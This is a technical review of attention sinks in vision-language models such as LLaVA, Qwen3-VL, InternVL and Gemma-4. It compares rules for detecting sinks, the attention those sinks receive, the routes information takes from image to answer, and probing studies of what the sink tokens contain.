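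$$c_j = \frac{(k_j - \bar{k}) \cdot (k_t - \bar{k})}{\|k_j - \bar{k}\| \, \|k_t - \bar{k}\|}$$

Here $k_j$ is the key of the image token, $k_t$ the key of the text sink and $\bar{k}$ the average key of all the image tokens. The result runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. The team computes it separately for each set of keys in a layer and averages the results.

Subtracting the average key removes what all the image keys have in common. Suppose the average key is (10, 0, 0) and the text sink's key is (10, 6, 0). Before subtraction, an ordinary token with key (10, 0, 2) has a cosine of 0.84 with the text sink, and a sink with key (10, 3, 0) has a cosine of 0.97. Both cosines are high because all three keys share a first coordinate of 10. After subtracting the average key, the ordinary token's cosine is 0 and the sink's is 1.

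Zhang and colleagues flag a token as a sink when its centred cosine exceeds 0.5, and they use this rule to choose which keys to edit when they remove sinks. In most of the models they studied, any threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 flags much the same tokens. Lower thresholds also flag ordinary tokens, and at 0.3 the rule flags 84 tokens per image in Qwen3-VL-8B.

### One image under every rule

The table shows an invented image of 576 tokens with a question about a dog. The norm and entry 650 come from CLIP's second-to-last layer, and the other columns come from one layer of the language model. Bold figures pass the rule for their column.

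| Patch | Norm (100 or more) | Entry 650 (60 or more) | Sink-dimension value (20 or more) | Attention, times uniform (100 or more, off the object) | Centred key cosine (above 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | **175** | **160** | 3 | 8 | 0.1 |
| Wall | **110** | 45 | 2 | 6 | 0.1 |
| Cloud | 45 | 4 | **45** | **120** | **0.95** |
| Grass | 50 | 5 | **35** | 12 | **0.90** |
| Dog | 55 | 3 | 2 | 105 | 0.0 |
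| Other 571 tokens | Up to 60 | Up to 30 | Below 10 | 0.6 on average | Below 0.4 |

No token passes every rule, and no token passes both an encoder rule and a language-model rule. The sky token is a sink under every encoder rule. The wall token passes the norm rule but fails the rule that checks entry 650, because its norm is spread over many entries. It would also fail the norm rule if SigLIP's threshold of 120 were applied by mistake. The cloud and grass tokens look ordinary at the encoder's output and become sinks in the language model. The grass token has the internal state of a sink and a matching key, but it receives too little attention to pass the 100-fold rule. The dog token receives enough attention but fails because it lies on the object.

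The separation between encoder sinks and language-model sinks can be less clear in real images, because an encoder sink may also attract a lot of attention in the language model. But when Fan and colleagues applied the norm rule and Kang's rule to LLaVA-1.5-7B, the two rules picked out different clusters of tokens.

### How many tokens each rule finds

| Rule | Model | Tokens per image |
|---|---|---|
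| Entry 650 at 60 or more | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 2.6 |
| Norm of 100 or more | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Typically 3 to 5 |
| Top 2% of norms | Any encoder with 576 patches | About 11.5 on average |
| Entry 1076 at 40 or more | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | About 20, over all views of the image |
| Raw value of entry 2533 at 20 or more, excluding encoder sinks | LLaVA-1.5-7B, at each layer from layer 2 | About 7 |
| 100 times uniform attention, off the object | Qwen3-VL-8B, at one layer | 3.9 |
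| Centred key cosine above 0.5 | Qwen3-VL-8B, at the same layer | About 7 |

The first two rows are for the same encoder and layer. The small difference between them could come from the images or from tokens like the wall token. Either way, fewer than 1% of LLaVA's image tokens are encoder sinks.

The rule in the third row differs from the others. Baxevanakis and colleagues pool the tokens of many images for each model and label those with norms above the 98th percentile as outliers. The 2% figure comes from the share of outliers in DINOv2-giant, but the rule labels 2% of tokens as outliers in every model, even DINO and the base-size DINOv2, which Baxevanakis and colleagues themselves describe as having none.

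For LLaVA's encoder, this rule would select 11 or 12 tokens in an average image, but perhaps only three to five are real outliers. Most of the "sinks" would therefore be ordinary tokens, and comparing them with the other tokens would understate any difference between real sinks and ordinary tokens.

The last two rows differ because the attention rule excludes three of the seven tokens that the key rule flags in Qwen3-VL-8B. These three receive between 10 and 100 times the uniform share of attention, and their keys match the text sink's key as closely as the other four tokens' keys do. Zhang and colleagues regard them as real sinks that fall below an arbitrary attention threshold.

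### Is there a real gap?

A threshold is arbitrary unless few tokens lie near it. The best evidence that few do is plots of the values, which show separate groups in other encoders as well as in DINOv2-giant. Choi and colleagues plotted entry 650 in CLIP for all 172,800 tokens of their 300 images. Ordinary tokens lay below about 50 and encoder sinks above about 70, so the threshold of 60 falls in an empty gap. The gap is wider in SigLIP, where most tokens lie below 10 at entry 1076 and the sinks lie above 40.

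Luo and colleagues report a similar break in CLIP's norms, for example from 177.7 for one token to 47.5 for the next. To test whether the exact threshold matters, they trained small VLMs that send encoder sinks and ordinary tokens through separate projectors, with the threshold set at 80, 90, 100, 110 or 120. Scores on MME, a benchmark of perception and reasoning, changed by less than 0.2% with either CLIP or SigLIP as the encoder.

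One would expect that result if hardly any tokens had norms between 80 and 120, or if a few did but the score didn't depend on which projector they went through. The plots are therefore better evidence for the gap than the benchmark is. Together, the plots and the benchmark make it unlikely that a slightly different cutoff at one layer explains the dispute over LLaVA-1.5-7B. The choice of layer, and of what to measure, can change which tokens are selected much more.

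### A comparison of six detectors

Zhang and colleagues compared how well six features of a token identify sinks. They started with ten VLMs from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL, Gemma-4 and Pixtral families. For each model, they excluded the first quarter of the layers and chose the layer where sinks took the largest share of attention to the image. The comparison covers the seven models in which that share exceeded 15%. The images came from V\*, a benchmark of questions about small details in large photographs, which also supplies the boxes that the attention rule needs.

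The score is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen sink ranks above a randomly chosen non-sink on the feature. On a scale of 0 to 100, a perfect detector scores 100 and random guessing scores 50. A score below 50 means the feature tends to rank non-sinks above sinks.

| Feature that should mark a sink | Mean AUC | Lowest AUC in any model |
|---|---|---|
| Large norm of the hidden state | 80.1 | 25.0 |
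| Small norm of the value | 72.0 | 8.0 |
| Small norm of the key | 77.4 | 49.0 |
| Attention scores that vary little between question tokens | 78.4 | 65.0 |
| Plain cosine with the text sink's key | 99.0 | 94.0 |
| Centred cosine with the text sink's key | 99.9 | 99.0 |

The hidden-state norm has a poor average AUC only because of Gemma-4. Its AUC is 99 or 100 in the other four models with sinks, but 93, 44 and 25 in the three Gemma-4 models. Most Gemma-4 layers use a sliding window, which lets a token attend only to a limited number of the tokens before it. In these layers, the question is too far from the text sink to attend to it. The image tokens that receive the attention instead have fairly normal norms, so a large norm is a good sign of a sink only in some designs.

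The centred cosine is the only feature that works in every family, but when sinks are rare, a feature can have a high AUC and still rank many ordinary tokens above them. If an image has one sink among 3,300 tokens and 33 ordinary tokens rank above it, the AUC is still 99. Zhang and colleagues therefore also measured what share of the top *k* tokens were sinks, where *k* is the number of sinks in the image. For the centred cosine, this share was 95% or more outside Gemma-4, but 61%, 18% and 7% in the three Gemma-4 models. The hidden-state norm has the same problem in Pixtral, where its AUC rounds to 100 but it never ranks the single sink first.

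The comparison also favours keys to some extent. The study defines sinks by attention, and a token's key is the only thing about it that affects how much attention it gets, so some property of the key was bound to do well. That property didn't have to be alignment with the text sink, and there is at least one exception. In InternVL3.5-2B, a single image token at layer 7 passes the 100-fold mark with a centred cosine of −0.03. The model isn't among the seven because that token receives only 8% of the attention to the image.

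Zhang and colleagues count a token outside the target object as a sink if it receives 100 times the uniform share of attention, regardless of where it originated. They test the norm of the hidden state inside the language model, so the low scores for that norm don't count against the norm rules for encoders. LLaVA-1.5-7B was not among their ten models, and its encoder sinks would probably fail the 100-fold test, since Luo and colleagues found that they receive about seven times as much attention as other image tokens. A VLM that Zhang and colleagues class as free of sinks can still have high-norm tokens in its encoder.

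## Following the tokens into the language model

Once an encoder sink enters the language model, its contents can reach the answer only through attention. Luo and colleagues measured how much attention these tokens get in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Using 300 image–question pairs, they grouped the image tokens by their norm in CLIP and averaged the attention each group received while the model wrote its answer. Tokens with higher norms in the encoder received more attention in the language model. The same trend appeared in two TinyLLaVA models and in InternVL2.5-4B.

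### Attention per token and per group

The team then used 1,000 pairs to compare encoder sinks, language-model sinks and ordinary tokens. The table gives the average attention that one token of each kind received.

| Model | Encoder sink | Language-model sink | Ordinary token | Encoder sink relative to ordinary token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLLaVA-0.5B | 0.72% | 1.81% | 0.13% | 5.5 times |
| TinyLLaVA-3B | 3.29% | 3.67% | 0.11% | 30 times |
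| InternVL2.5-4B | 1.17% | 0.54% | 0.34% | 3.4 times |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 1.13% | 1.27% | 0.153% | 7.4 times |

In all four models, encoder sinks receive several times as much attention as ordinary tokens. They receive more attention than language-model sinks in some models and less in others.

The figures for LLaVA-1.5-7B look different when added up by group, though these sums are inferred from the averages and not reported by the team. Four encoder sinks at 1.13% each receive about 4.5% of the attention. Seven language-model sinks, the typical number that Choi and colleagues found at one layer, receive 8.9%, and the remaining 565 tokens receive 86.6%. The total is almost exactly 100%, so the percentages must be shares of the attention paid to the image, excluding the text. If the image received 20% of all attention, the four encoder sinks would together receive 0.9%.

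A uniform share would be 1/576, or 0.174%, so an encoder sink receives about 6.5 times that share and a language-model sink about 7.3 times. Both are far below the 100-fold threshold that Zhang and colleagues use to define a sink. But an average over layers can hide a peak in one of them. A token that received 100 times the uniform share in one of 32 layers and exactly the uniform share in the others would average only about four times the uniform share.

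Choi and colleagues looked at single layers instead. Using 300 GQA questions, they measured attention from the last input token, where the model starts its answer. Both kinds of sink received clearly more attention per token than ordinary tokens. In LLaVA-OneVision-7B, encoder sinks received more than language-model sinks.

### What the projector does to a spike

CLIP's layers preserve an encoder sink's spike at entry 650 because they add to the existing vector. The projector has no such residual connection and replaces the vector with a new one. Choi and colleagues argue that this spreads the spike over many entries. If *s* is the value at entry 650 and $w_m$ is the column of weights that belongs to entry *m*, the projector's first layer computes

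$$y = s\,w_{650} + \sum_{m \neq 650} x[m]\,w_m + b$$

before applying a nonlinear function and a second layer of the same form. The spike is therefore multiplied by a whole column of weights and affects every number in the output. For illustration, suppose that *s* is 160, that the other 1,023 entries have size 1 and that all weights have size 0.02, with random signs throughout. The spike then adds or subtracts 3.2 at every output, whereas the other entries together typically contribute about 0.64. The token arrives in the language model with a large norm but no single dominant entry, which is what Choi and colleagues saw in LLaVA-1.5-7B.

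The equation also suggests why encoder sinks from different images look so similar after projection. The column $w_{650}$ is the same for every image, so the largest part of the output always has the same pattern. Any information about the particular image has to be in the smaller remainder or in the size of the spike.

Luo and colleagues did find dominant entries in these tokens, but much later in the network, at the language model's second-to-last layer. There, the encoder sinks in LLaVA-1.5-7B had high values at entries 982, 2494 and 3263, whatever the image or question. Language-model sinks had high values at entries 1415 and 2533, the same entries as the text sink. The two findings are compatible if the projector spreads the original spike and the language model's layers then build up new ones.

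The timing of the spikes during training fits this explanation. Luo and colleagues tracked the four largest entries of the projected sinks while training their own 3-billion-parameter VLM. In the first stage, which trains only the projector, no entry stood out. After 200 steps the largest values were 9.2, 8.6 and 8.4, and different entries were largest at each later checkpoint. The second stage trains both the projector and the language model. After 400 steps of this stage, entry 743 had reached 44.0 and entry 293 had reached 18.2, and these two were still the largest at step 3,600. Because both are trained together, the experiment can't show whether the projector or the language model produces the new spikes. Unlike LLaVA, this VLM also had a separate projector for encoder sinks.

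Because the entries differ, Luo and colleagues argue that identifying sinks by entries 1415 and 2533 alone risks mixing up the effects of two kinds of token. A rule based on those entries would tend to miss encoder sinks and count them as ordinary tokens.

### Why a large norm can't attract attention by itself

The link between norm and attention makes it tempting to conclude that long vectors attract attention because they are long. The design of the language model rules this out. Before computing queries, keys and values, each layer of a Llama-type model applies a step called RMSNorm:

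$$\text{RMSNorm}(x) = g \odot \frac{x}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{m=1}^{D} x[m]^2}}$$

Here *g* is a learned list of factors, one per entry, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. If every entry of *x* becomes *c* times as large, for any positive *c*, the numerator and the denominator both grow by the factor *c*, and

$$\text{RMSNorm}(cx) = \text{RMSNorm}(x)$$

Each layer of the language model normalizes a token's vector before computing attention, so making the vector longer without changing its direction doesn't change the result (apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero). The layer computes the key and value by applying fixed matrices to this result, so they don't change either, and neither does the attention score. Two tokens whose vectors point in the same direction therefore receive the same attention in that layer, apart from any effect of their positions,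 even if one vector is a hundred times longer. The extra attention that encoder sinks receive must therefore come from the direction of their vectors.

Zhang and colleagues found that image sinks in Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL3.5-8B and Pixtral-12B have some of the shortest keys in the image, so key length doesn't explain why these sinks attract attention.

A large norm can preserve a token's direction. Each layer computes its update from the normalised vector, so the update doesn't grow with the token's norm, but the layer adds it to the original, unnormalised vector. An update of length 5 at right angles to a token's vector turns it by 27 degrees if the vector has length 10, but by only 3 degrees if it has length 100. If a token arrives with a direction that many queries match, a large norm helps it keep attracting attention in later layers.

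Fan and colleagues tested this effect on image tokens in general, which have much larger norms than text tokens. They multiplied all the projected image vectors by 0.01 before the first layer. The early layers then changed the image tokens about as much as they change text tokens, and the model became worse at understanding images. The first attention step computes the same keys and values with or without the rescaling, so the harm must come from how far the updates turn the shortened vectors. The model seems to depend on image tokens passing through the early layers nearly unchanged. The experiment didn't rescale the encoder sinks separately, so we can't tell from it whether the sinks need their large norms.

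### How language-model sinks form

Language-model sinks get their spikes from the same mechanism as the text sink, which is the start token. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, early feed-forward networks write large values at entries 1415 and 2533 of a few image tokens, and residual connections carry these values through the later layers. Fan and colleagues found that the second layer's feed-forward network suddenly turns the vectors of these image tokens to almost the same direction as the start token's. The five image tokens most similar to the start token at that point stayed among the most similar in later layers. When the team made the sink tokens skip this network, those tokens became less similar to the start token and received much less attention.

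Sun, Canziani and colleagues' account of normalisation implies that an image token with spikes in the same entries as the text sink has nearly the same key, so queries that match the text sink also match the image token.

Zhang and colleagues tested the last part of this chain in four VLMs, on 20 images, by editing keys at the layer where sinks held the most attention. Tokens whose keys pointed in the text sink's direction held between 36% and 75% of the attention paid to the image. Removing that direction from their keys reduced this share to zero in three models, whereas removing a random direction barely changed it. In the fourth, Pixtral-12B, the share only halved. Most image keys in that model point away from the text sink, so a key with no component in the sink's direction still stands out. Setting the component to the median across all image keys reduced the share to zero. When the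 team instead copied the text sink's key to eight randomly chosen image tokens, those tokens took 91% to 97% of the attention to the image.

This explains why a token with the right key becomes a sink, but not why the language model picks out those particular tokens. Part of the reason seems to arise before the tokens enter the language model. Fan and colleagues found that in LLaVA-1.5-7B, the tokens that later become sinks in the language model already resemble one another across images when they enter it, with cosine similarities above 0.95.

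Choi and colleagues saw a clearer case in LLaVA-OneVision-7B. Its future language-model sinks leave the encoder with raised values in some secondary entries, and enter the language model with norms between those of encoder sinks and ordinary tokens. By layer 4, the feed-forward networks have added a spike at entry 458, one of the language model's own sink dimensions, to both kinds of sink. The encoder sinks of this VLM therefore spike in the same dimension as text sinks, whereas Luo and colleagues found that the encoder sinks of LLaVA-1.5-7B have different dominant entries from text sinks. Language-model sinks are named for where they acquire their spike, but the encoder may already have made them different from ordinary tokens.

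A token can also have such a key without massive activations. In Gemma-4's sliding-window layers, where the question can't reach the text sink, the image sinks have norms within a factor of two of the median, yet their keys still point partly in the text sink's direction. To test whether these tokens were substitutes for the text sink, Zhang and colleagues shrank the images from about 1,080 tokens to 261, so that the whole prompt fitted inside the window. In these layers, the image's share of the question's attention fell from 51–60% to 14–19%, and the text before the image, previously out of reach, received 37–49%. Shrinking the images also made them coarser, but the shift to text is what one would expect if the image tokens had been substituting for the text sink.

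### One encoder, two language models

If language-model sinks depend on the language model, changing it should change the sinks even when the encoder stays the same. Zhang and colleagues found two VLMs that come close to this test, InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B. They share a vision encoder but use different language models, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 respectively. Image sinks hold 2% of the attention to the image in InternVL3-8B and 24% in InternVL3.5-8B. The table gives these and other results at each VLM's peak layer, where its sinks hold the largest share.

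| VLM | Language model | Sinks per image | Attention per sink, times uniform | Share of attention to the image | Peak layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5 | 0.4 | 93 | 2% | 13 of 28 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen3 | 1.5 | 342 | 24% | 30 of 36 |
| InternVL3.5-2B | Qwen3 | 1.0 | 151 | 8% | 7 of 28 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3 | 3.9 | 1,259 | 66% | 30 of 36 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Qwen3 | 4.9 | 1,049 | 73% | 29 of 36 |
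| Qwen3-VL-2B | Qwen3 | 2.7 | 163 | 12% | 27 of 28 |
| Pixtral-12B | Mistral | 1.0 | 2,093 | 76% | 27 of 40 |
| Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4 | 4.4 | 205 | 63% | 43 of 48 |

The InternVL comparison is strong evidence that a vision encoder alone doesn't determine how much attention image sinks attract. It isn't perfectly controlled, because the two VLMs had different training and system prompts. The language model's family alone doesn't determine it either, since the share ranges from 8% to 73% among the VLMs built on Qwen3, with weaker sinks in the smallest models.

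The Qwen3-VL results also suggest that strong sinks can form without a group of near-identical tokens from the encoder. Fan and colleagues looked for such groups in Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and Qwen3-VL and found none like those in LLaVA. Yet Qwen3-VL-8B has some of the strongest image sinks in the table, and they don't appear until about halfway through its language model.

A token that receives a large share of attention can still contribute little to the output, because attention weights multiply value vectors, which may be short. In Qwen3-VL-8B, Qwen3-VL-4B, InternVL3.5-8B and Pixtral-12B, the sinks' value vectors are less than a tenth as long as those of a typical image token. At the peak layer, the sinks receive 29% to 77% of the attention to the image, but the vectors they contribute are only 3% to 16% as long as the whole attention output. In Gemma-4, the sinks have value vectors of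 normal length and supply most of the output of their layers. Luo and colleagues report only attention weights for LLaVA, so their figures don't show how much the encoder sinks add to the output.

### Does the language model attend to encoder sinks?

Luo and colleagues treat the language model's attention to encoder sinks as a sign that the sinks are important. Fan and colleagues report that tokens with high norms in the encoder don't receive high attention in the language model, which "largely disregards" them. Both describe LLaVA-1.5-7B, but the studies differ in several ways that could affect their results.

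| Study | Tokens | Attention measured | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Norm of at least 100 at CLIP's second-to-last layer | From the answer, averaged | About seven times that of ordinary tokens |
| Choi and colleagues | A spike at entry 650 at the same layer | From the last input token, layer by layer | More than ordinary tokens |
| Fan and colleagues | Norm above 75 at CLIP's last layer | Within the language model, described in words | Little |
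| Zhang and colleagues | 100 times uniform attention, off the object | From the question, at the peak layer | From 2% to 81% of attention to the image, in ten newer VLMs |

One possible explanation is that the rules select different tokens, since Fan and colleagues measured norms one layer after the layer LLaVA uses. However, their sinks formed a tight cluster, so it is unlikely that many of them were ordinary tokens.

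Choi and colleagues found that encoder sinks in LLaVA-OneVision-7B received more than their share of attention at every layer. This makes it less likely that the choice of layers also matters, as it could if encoder sinks attracted attention only in some layers.

The two teams are most likely making different comparisons. Seven times as much attention as an ordinary token is a clear preference, but four such tokens together still receive only about 4.5% of the attention to the image, and a much smaller share of the total once the text sink is counted. Both "strong preference" and "near-neglect" are fair descriptions of this. The teams' comparisons with language-model sinks are harder to reconcile, since Luo and colleagues found that the two kinds of sink receive almost equal attention (1.13% and 1.27%), whereas Fan and colleagues contrast them. Applying both norm rules to the same images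 and plotting the attention for each layer would show whether the findings really conflict.

The comparison of the two InternVL models doesn't settle this question, because even in a VLM where sinks hold only 2% of the attention under the 100-fold rule, encoder sinks could still receive several times the ordinary amount. Luo and colleagues found that they receive 3.4 times the ordinary amount in the older InternVL2.5-4B, which the 100-fold rule would miss.

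### Routes from the image to the answer

Information in an image token can reach the answer directly, when the last token of the input attends to the image token. It can also go through the question, when the question's tokens attend to the image token and the last token then attends to them. *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) found that information in LLaVA models mostly takes the second route. The team blocked attention between chosen groups of tokens in nine neighbouring layers at a time and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell. They used six types of question from GQA, and included only questions that the models answered correctly without any blocking.

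In LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers, preventing the question tokens from attending to the image in roughly the first five layers lowered the probability of the answer by about 60% on average. Doing so around layer 10 caused a second drop of about 21% for four of the six question types. Blocking only the patches that showed the object in question mainly reproduced the second drop, and blocking all the other patches mainly reproduced the first. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues conclude that the question tokens first receive general information from the whole image and then details of the relevant object. In the middle layers, the last token receives the combined information from the question tokens. Preventing the last token from attending directly to the image had little effect.

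A summary of the whole image would be most useful at the first stage. Encoder sinks usually lie on the background, so they are among the "other" patches that matter at that stage. This is only circumstantial evidence that the sinks play a role, because the team blocked all these patches together, including hundreds of ordinary tokens. The transfer from the other patches was also weaker in LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model at the centre of the dispute.

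Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, found that the direct route matters more than this suggests. Blocking a route shows whether a model can manage without it, which isn't the same as whether the model normally uses it. Salazar and colleagues therefore used causal patching. They took two images that called for different answers to the same question, ran the model on both, and copied the hidden states of selected tokens from the second run into the first. They then measured how far the answer moved towards the one for the second image:

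$$\text{restoration} = \frac{p_{\text{copied}} - p_1}{p_2 - p_1}$$

Each term is the probability that the model assigns to the second image's answer. $p_1$ comes from the normal run on the first image, $p_2$ from the normal run on the second, and $p_{\text{copied}}$ from the run on the first image with the copied hidden states. A score of 1 means that the copied tokens carry all the information needed to change the answer, and 0 means that they carry none.

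In a related test, the team copied the question's tokens at every layer and left the image tokens unchanged, so that the two groups pointed to different answers. The table shows how often Qwen3-VL-4B's answer matched the question's tokens. In the other cases, it matched the image tokens.

| Task | Drawings of simple shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Name an object | 0% | 3.3% |
| Say where one object is relative to another | 98.0% | 91.4% |
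| Say where an object is in the image | 0% | 89.9% |

The model uses the direct route to name objects and the route through the question to judge spatial relations. The route it uses to locate an object in the image depends on the kind of picture. The wording of the question also affects the route. When Salazar and colleagues listed the possible answers in the prompt, object naming shifted towards the route through the question. Three of the six question types that Zhang, Yadav and colleagues used offer a choice of answers, which may be one reason they saw so little direct transfer.

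Luo and colleagues measured the attention sinks receive from the answer, and Choi and colleagues measured it from the last input token, so both could miss information that the question's tokens had already collected. Zhang and colleagues measured attention from the question, so they could miss information that passes directly from the image to the answer. A token that receives little attention in one of these measurements may receive more in another, and the difference may depend on the task.

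The depth at which a sink receives attention also matters. *SAGE* (2026) compared attention maps for different prompts about the same image. In the early and late layers, attention fell on nearly the same regions for every prompt, but in the middle layers it depended more on the prompt. The strongest sinks in Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B receive their largest share of attention at layer 30 of 36. If those models have transferred most of the relevant image information by then, attention to the sinks there would have little effect on the answer.

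Finally, the routes can replace each other. When Salazar and colleagues disrupted the direct route, the models sent the information through the question instead and still performed the task. So a model may have been using some tokens even if it answers just as well after losing access to them.

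## Reading the content of the tokens

Attention weights show how much a model takes from a token, but not what the token contains. To find out, Luo et al. and Choi et al. trained probes on the vectors of sink tokens, while Fan et al. compared the vectors with words and with sinks from other images. The two approaches led to conclusions that seem incompatible, but the same vectors could produce both sets of results.

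### Relevance maps

Luo and colleagues began with the attention heads inside CLIP. Each head produces a table of weights in which $\alpha_{ij}$ is how strongly token *i* attends to token *j*. For a chosen token *j*, they arranged the column of weights $\alpha_{1j}, \alpha_{2j}, \ldots$ on the image grid. They call the result a relevance map, and it shows which patches attend to that token.

In the three images the team shows, an ordinary token receives attention mostly from neighbouring patches, while a sink receives it from a much larger region that varies by head. In CLIP's second-to-last layer, patches across the foreground attend to the sink in head 12, and patches across the background attend to it in head 10. The team concludes that sinks capture coarse context that matches each head's focus.

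However, a column of the table shows which tokens take information from the sink, whereas the sink's own sources are in its row, $\alpha_{j1}, \alpha_{j2}, \ldots$. A sink with the same key and value for every image could have the same relevance map if many patches had queries that matched its key. The maps therefore show that many tokens read from the sink, but reveal little about its content. Ma and colleagues' experiments on DINOv2 are better evidence of how global information enters the sink, because they show future sinks attending heavily to the class token.

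### Words from isolated tokens

Luo and colleagues then used the language model of LLaVA-1.5-7B as a decoder. They fed it the image tokens but blocked all attention to them, so no image token could take in information from another. The only other possible source of information was the system prompt, which is the same for every image. After each token passed through all the layers, the usual next-word prediction step converted the token's final hidden state into a word.

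The team did this for 300 images with a cat as the main object and 300 with a person. The words from the sink tokens were strongly associated with the main object, while ordinary tokens produced far fewer relevant words.

This is hard to explain if sinks are the same in every image. The language model's weights are fixed, so identical vectors would produce identical words. If sinks tend to produce "cat" for one set of images and "person" for the other, their vectors must differ between the two sets.

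It is less clear how much information the sinks hold. The language model has 32 layers of feed-forward networks, which could turn a vague trace of a furry animal into the word "cat". The comparison also favours sinks because it is based on words that describe the main object. A token from a patch of curtain should produce a word about curtains, and the team's examples include patches that correctly produce "cup" and "cell phone". Cats and people are also easy to tell apart, and the team shows the results as pictures of word frequencies, without accuracy figures.

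### Linear probes on photographs

Luo and colleagues do report accuracy figures for their linear probes. They used photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes with labelled objects. They averaged the vectors of all the vision encoder's sinks for each photograph, then trained a linear classifier on these averages. For comparison, they trained another classifier on the average of five randomly chosen ordinary tokens from each photograph. Each task had 4,000 training and 1,000 test examples. The table gives accuracy in percent.

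| Task | Chance | CLIP, ordinary | CLIP, sinks | SigLIP, ordinary | SigLIP, sinks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the object (10 categories) | 10 | 51.2 | 86.5 | 64.7 | 85.0 |
| Tell how bright the image is (4 levels) | 25 | 36.1 | 65.3 | 51.5 | 72.2 |
| Find the object's quadrant | 25 | 29.5 | 31.0 | 28.0 | 34.5 |
| Count the objects (1 to 4) | 25 | 44.7 | 55.5 | 49.5 | 59.9 |

For the brightness task, the team made four versions of each photograph. The naming and quadrant tasks used images with a single object from a list of common categories. The chance figures assume all answers are equally common. If photographs with one object outnumbered those with four, for example, a classifier could beat 25% on counting without any information about the image.

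Sinks in both encoders hold much more information than the comparison tokens about what the object is and how bright the scene is, but they hold little about where the object is. For CLIP, the sinks' lead on position is 15 test images out of 1,000, which could easily be chance. A coarse summary of the image would show roughly this pattern, and Darcet and colleagues saw a similar one in DINOv2.

The weak point of this experiment is the comparison with five random tokens. If an object covers a tenth of the image, five random patches all miss it 59% of the time. When one of the five lies on the object, averaging reduces its contribution to a fifth. Averaging affects the sinks much less, because sinks from the same image are very similar. The gap also depends on the set-up. When Baxevanakis and colleagues probed single tokens in a base-size OpenCLIP for ImageNet categories, sinks led by only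 about ten points.

The probes therefore show that a sink holds more global information than a handful of typical patches, but not that it holds anything missing from the other 570 or so tokens, all of which the language model also receives. A probe given all the ordinary tokens would better test whether the sinks add information.

### Linear probes inside the language model

Luo and colleagues probed vectors from the vision encoder, so their results don't show whether the information is still present after the projector. Choi and colleagues trained probes on hidden states at each layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B's language model, using images from CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes of simple solids such as cubes and spheres.

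They averaged the hidden states of the encoder sinks, of the language-model sinks and of five random ordinary tokens. The ordinary group excluded any token that became a sink at any layer, and the team followed the same five tokens through the whole network. The probes predicted four properties of the scene:

- Count: how many objects there are.
- Size: which of five size ranges the largest object falls into.
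- Colour: which of eight colours are present.
- Shape: which of three shapes are present.

Both kinds of sink gave better predictions than ordinary tokens on all four properties. The gap was widest for count, which can't be determined from any single patch. For colour and shape, the sinks were more accurate in the early and middle layers, but the gap gradually closed in the deeper ones. Accuracy for the sinks stayed level or rose with depth, so the language model doesn't erase the information.

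The encoder sinks' early lead is the most informative part of this result. Image tokens can attend to earlier image tokens inside the language model, so a sink may pick up new information from them. But sinks have had little opportunity to do so in the first few layers, so most of the information the probe detects at that stage probably came from CLIP through the projector. In the deeper layers, the probes can't distinguish the encoder's information from information the language model added.

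The result for language-model sinks is more surprising because they have the same spikes as the text sink, which comes before the image and contains no information about it. A vector with these spikes can evidently still hold image information in its other dimensions.

The baseline is probably even weaker here than in the COCO experiment, since much of a CLEVR scene is plain grey background. However, the encoder sinks' lead can't be explained by the number of tokens averaged, because the team found fewer than five encoder sinks in an average photograph. Language-model sinks are more numerous, which may have given them a slight advantage.

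### EmbedLens and the nearest word

Fan and colleagues wanted to know what image tokens contain before the language model has processed them. Their method, EmbedLens, compares each projected image token with the language model's input embeddings, which are the vectors that represent text when it enters the model. There is one embedding for each entry in the vocabulary, and an entry can be a word, a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark. For an image token *h* and the embedding $e_i$ of entry *i*, EmbedLens computes the cosine similarity and lists the *k* entries with the highest values:

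$$\text{EmbedLens}_k(h) = \text{TopK}_i\left(\frac{h \cdot e_i}{\|h\|\,\|e_i\|}\right)$$

When researchers apply EmbedLens to the projector's output, it uses none of the language model's layers. This avoids the main problem with Luo and colleagues' word distributions, which is that those layers could have contributed to the answer. Fan and colleagues also compared EmbedLens with the logit lens, an older method that uses the model's output step to convert a hidden state into words. On COCO photographs, EmbedLens recovered more of the correct object labels in the early and middle layers of several VLMs.

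The team also clustered the projected tokens of each image so that every token in a cluster had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with a chosen anchor token. They used the clusters and the nearest words to classify image tokens as sink, dead or alive.

| Group | How to recognise it | Nearest vocabulary entries |
|---|---|---|
| Sink | A large norm in CLIP, or a large sink-dimension value in the language model | "igh" for encoder sinks, "jav" for language-model sinks |
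| Dead | The largest cluster in each image, far from the text embeddings | Punctuation and fragments of words |
| Alive | All remaining tokens, which lie closer to the text embeddings | In some cases, words for an object, its colour or its number |

About 30% of the tokens are dead and about 60% are alive. That leaves about 10%, or 58 tokens, as sinks, whereas Choi and colleagues found about ten per image. Rounding in these percentages may explain part of the difference, but the sink group may also include tokens that would not count as sinks under a threshold rule.

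The team treats alive tokens as the only ones that carry information specific to the image. The "igh" result seems to support this, since the fragment is unrelated to the content of any photograph. But a nearest-entry search always returns something, even if nothing in the vocabulary is a good match.

EmbedLens also misses most of the information known to be there. Fan and colleagues applied it to tokens inside labelled object boxes and found that only about 2% had the correct object label among their nearest entries at the language model's input. The share rose to about 10% after the seventh layer. Because the method misses the correct label for most object tokens, its failure to find a label for a sink is weak evidence that the sink is empty.

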